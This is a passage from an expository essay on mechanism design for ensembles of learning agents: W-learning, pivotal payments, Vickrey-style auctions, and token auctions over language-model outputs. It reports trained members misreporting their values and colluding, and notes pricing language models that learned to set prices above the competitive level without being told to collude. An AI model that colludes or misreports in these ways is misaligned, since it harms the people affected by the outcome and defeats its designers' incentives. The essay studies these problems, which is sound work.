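Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of why losses can be a better basis for control than Q-values:

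| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the member with the largest Q-value decides, the agent takes action 1, for a total of 1.1. In W-learning, member 2 wins because it would lose 0.9 if the other member decided, while member 1 would lose only 0.1, so the total is 1.9.

Humphrys tested the method on a simulated house robot that cleaned up dirt, put out fires and watched strangers. These are the average scores per 100 steps:

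| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner with the overall reward | 6.3 |
| Hand-written strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning | 13.4 |
| A switch that learned which member to follow | 13.6 |
| Largest Q-value decides | 15.3 |

Choosing the action with the largest Q-value worked best, despite the example above. Humphrys explains that such conflicts were rare in the house, because two actions that were about equally good for one member were usually similar movements, and so about equally good for the other.

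The scale problem remains even when members report their weights honestly. In an appendix on "exaggeration", Humphrys's thesis proves that multiplying a member's rewards by a constant leaves its preferred actions unchanged but multiplies its weights by the same constant. The members could not change their own rewards. Instead, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, searched for the reward sizes that gave the whole robot the best score. If it had selected each member's reward size for that member's own success, the sizes would probably have risen to the maximum allowed.

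A weight can also be too high by accident. W-learning does not update the winner's weight, because the winner loses nothing and updates would lower its weight until it lost control. An inflated starting weight may therefore never be corrected. For this reason, Humphrys started all the weights at zero or below.

To keep reports honest in this way, the engineer has to know each member's reward and control its training. This is realistic when one team builds the whole ensemble, but less so when the members belong to different companies.

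### Charging members for their influence

Payments can make honesty profitable even when nobody can inspect the members' rewards. Under the pivotal mechanism, the agent takes the action a* with the largest total of reported values. Each member then pays for the loss that its report causes the others:

payment of member i = max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s,a) − Σⱼ Qⱼ(s,a*), where both sums leave out member i

In the five-member table, c wins. It is worth 40 to member 4 and a total of 4 to the other four members. Without member 4, the agent would have taken d, which is worth 22 to those four. Member 4 therefore pays the difference, 18, which leaves it with 22. The other members pay nothing, because c would still win if any one of them were removed.

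Exaggerating no longer benefits a member. If member 5 reports 30 for d, d wins. But the others get only 16 from d and would get 43 from c without member 5, so member 5 pays 27 for an action worth 10 to it. More generally, a member's value minus its payment equals the total value of the chosen action to everyone, minus an amount that the member cannot affect. The member therefore does best when the agent maximizes the true total, which an honest report ensures if the others are honest too.

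The payment must not go to the other members in a way that depends on their own reports, because that would give them a new reason to distort those reports. With trained agents, the designer can simply subtract the payment from the member's training reward. Values also change as the agent moves through its environment, and economists have a version of the mechanism for that case, called the dynamic pivot mechanism. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists it among the main developments in its field.

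Payments leave two problems unsolved. The first is scale, because members report their values truthfully in whatever unit their rewards happen to have.

The second problem is collusion. If members 1 and 2 both report 50 for a, it wins with a total of 100. Either report alone would have been enough, so neither member changes the outcome and neither pays. Each gets 10 instead of 1, while the true total falls from 44 to 20. Learning agents may find such arrangements by themselves. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, language models that set prices came to set them above the competitive level without instructions to collude, as Q-learning algorithms had done earlier. Those agents were separate sellers, so the result only suggests what members inside one agent might learn.

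### Auctions for the right to act

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) built an agent whose members buy and sell control. Each member can perform one action. In every state the members bid in a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder acts but pays only the second-highest bid. A member's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so in a single auction its best bid is its true value.

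The winner also receives the environment's reward and sells the next state to the next winner:

gain = r(s,a) + γ × highest bid in s′ − second-highest bid in s

If later members bid correctly, the first two terms add up to the action's Q-value. Chang and colleagues proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for every member to bid its action's optimal Q-value, and the highest bidder then always takes the best action.

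However, other equilibria exist. If two members' actions are worth 1 and 2, bids of 100 and 0 are stable, because the first member wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. Inflated bids can also create a bubble. The previous winner receives the highest bid, but the new winner pays only the second-highest, so an inflated bid costs the bidder nothing and makes the previous action look more valuable than it is.

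The remedy is to give every member a clone that can perform the same action. The member and its clone have the same value, so when both bid that value, the highest and second-highest bids are equal. Competition between them also makes extreme bids risky.

In a test with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the cloned members' bids came closest to the true values. A harder test was a chain of states with a reward of 0.8 at the right end. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules:

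- Winners pay their own bid to the previous winner. Without clones, members learned to bid almost nothing, because a lower winning bid meant a lower price.
- Winners pay the second-highest bid, and the previous winner receives the highest. Bids were close to the optimal Q-values, but bubbles made the member that moved left outbid the one that moved right, with or without clones.
- Winners pay the second-highest bid, and the previous winner receives the same amount. With clones, this version learned the best policy from the least experience. Without them, bids again fell to almost nothing, but here the cause was that the payments themselves shrank at each step back along the chain.

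With clones and the third payment rule, the agent also adapted faster than a conventional hierarchical learner when a reward moved from one goal to another. Its average return was 0.933 out of 1 on a task where it rotated and shifted images of digits until a fixed classifier recognized them.

These bids and the votes in the trolley experiments show trained members misreporting when it benefits them. The bidders in the chain learned to understate their values under the first payment rule, and the trolley voters learned to spend their whole budget on a slight preference. Both results come from small simulated worlds in which training rewarded the members directly for the effects of their reports. The endless escalation under unlimited averages and sums is predicted from the payoffs, and the same reasoning does not apply to ordinary ensembles whose Q-values only predict returns.

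The auction's members also have no conflict of goals, since all their income ultimately comes from one environmental reward. The guarantee would not carry over to members with different rewards, because a losing bidder would still care which action the winner took. Suppose two members each value a at 10, a third values c at 15, and the other values are 0. If they bid these amounts, the third member wins and pays 10, although a is worth 20 in total. Each supporter of a would like the other to pay for it. Humphrys raised a similar objection in his thesis to an earlier bidding system by Eric Baum, in which only the winner received a reward: members that wanted the same thing would still bid against each other, and there was no room for compromise. The pivotal mechanism would choose a here, because it adds up the reports of everyone who benefits.

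### Auctions over language-model outputs

Advertisers that want to influence a language model's answers have conflicting interests and can pay with real money. In the token auction that Dütting and colleagues proposed in 2024, each participant submits a single number as its bid, and its language model supplies probabilities for the next token. The auction combines the probabilities and sets the payments. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* explains that suitable payments can make honest bidding optimal if and only if a higher bid never reduces the bidder's influence.

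The payments follow a formula similar to one by the economist Roger Myerson. Take a simplified case with a linear pool, in which a participant's weight is w(b) = b/(b + 1) if it bids b and its rival bids 1. If the participant's gain is its value multiplied by its weight, Myerson's payment is

payment = b·w(b) − ∫ w(z) dz, integrating from 0 to b

For a participant whose true value is 1, the results are:

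| Bid | Weight | Payment | Gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The honest bid is best, because the extra weight from a higher bid costs more than it is worth.

Other auctions work on whole replies or images. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) presents MOSAIC, a mechanism for parties that disagree about a model's reply and can reasonably be asked to pay. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), an auction sets each advertisement's prominence, and a language model then writes a summary that includes the advertisements. Honest bidding is optimal if a higher bid buys more prominence, more prominence brings more clicks, and the system's click predictions are unbiased. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the approach to image models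 so that several advertisers can share one banner.

The condition for token auctions applies only to the bid, not to the reported probabilities. Suppose a participant with half the weight in a linear pool gives its favorite token a probability of 0.6, which contributes 0.3 to that token's pooled probability. If it could report a probability of 1, it would contribute 0.5 without raising its bid.
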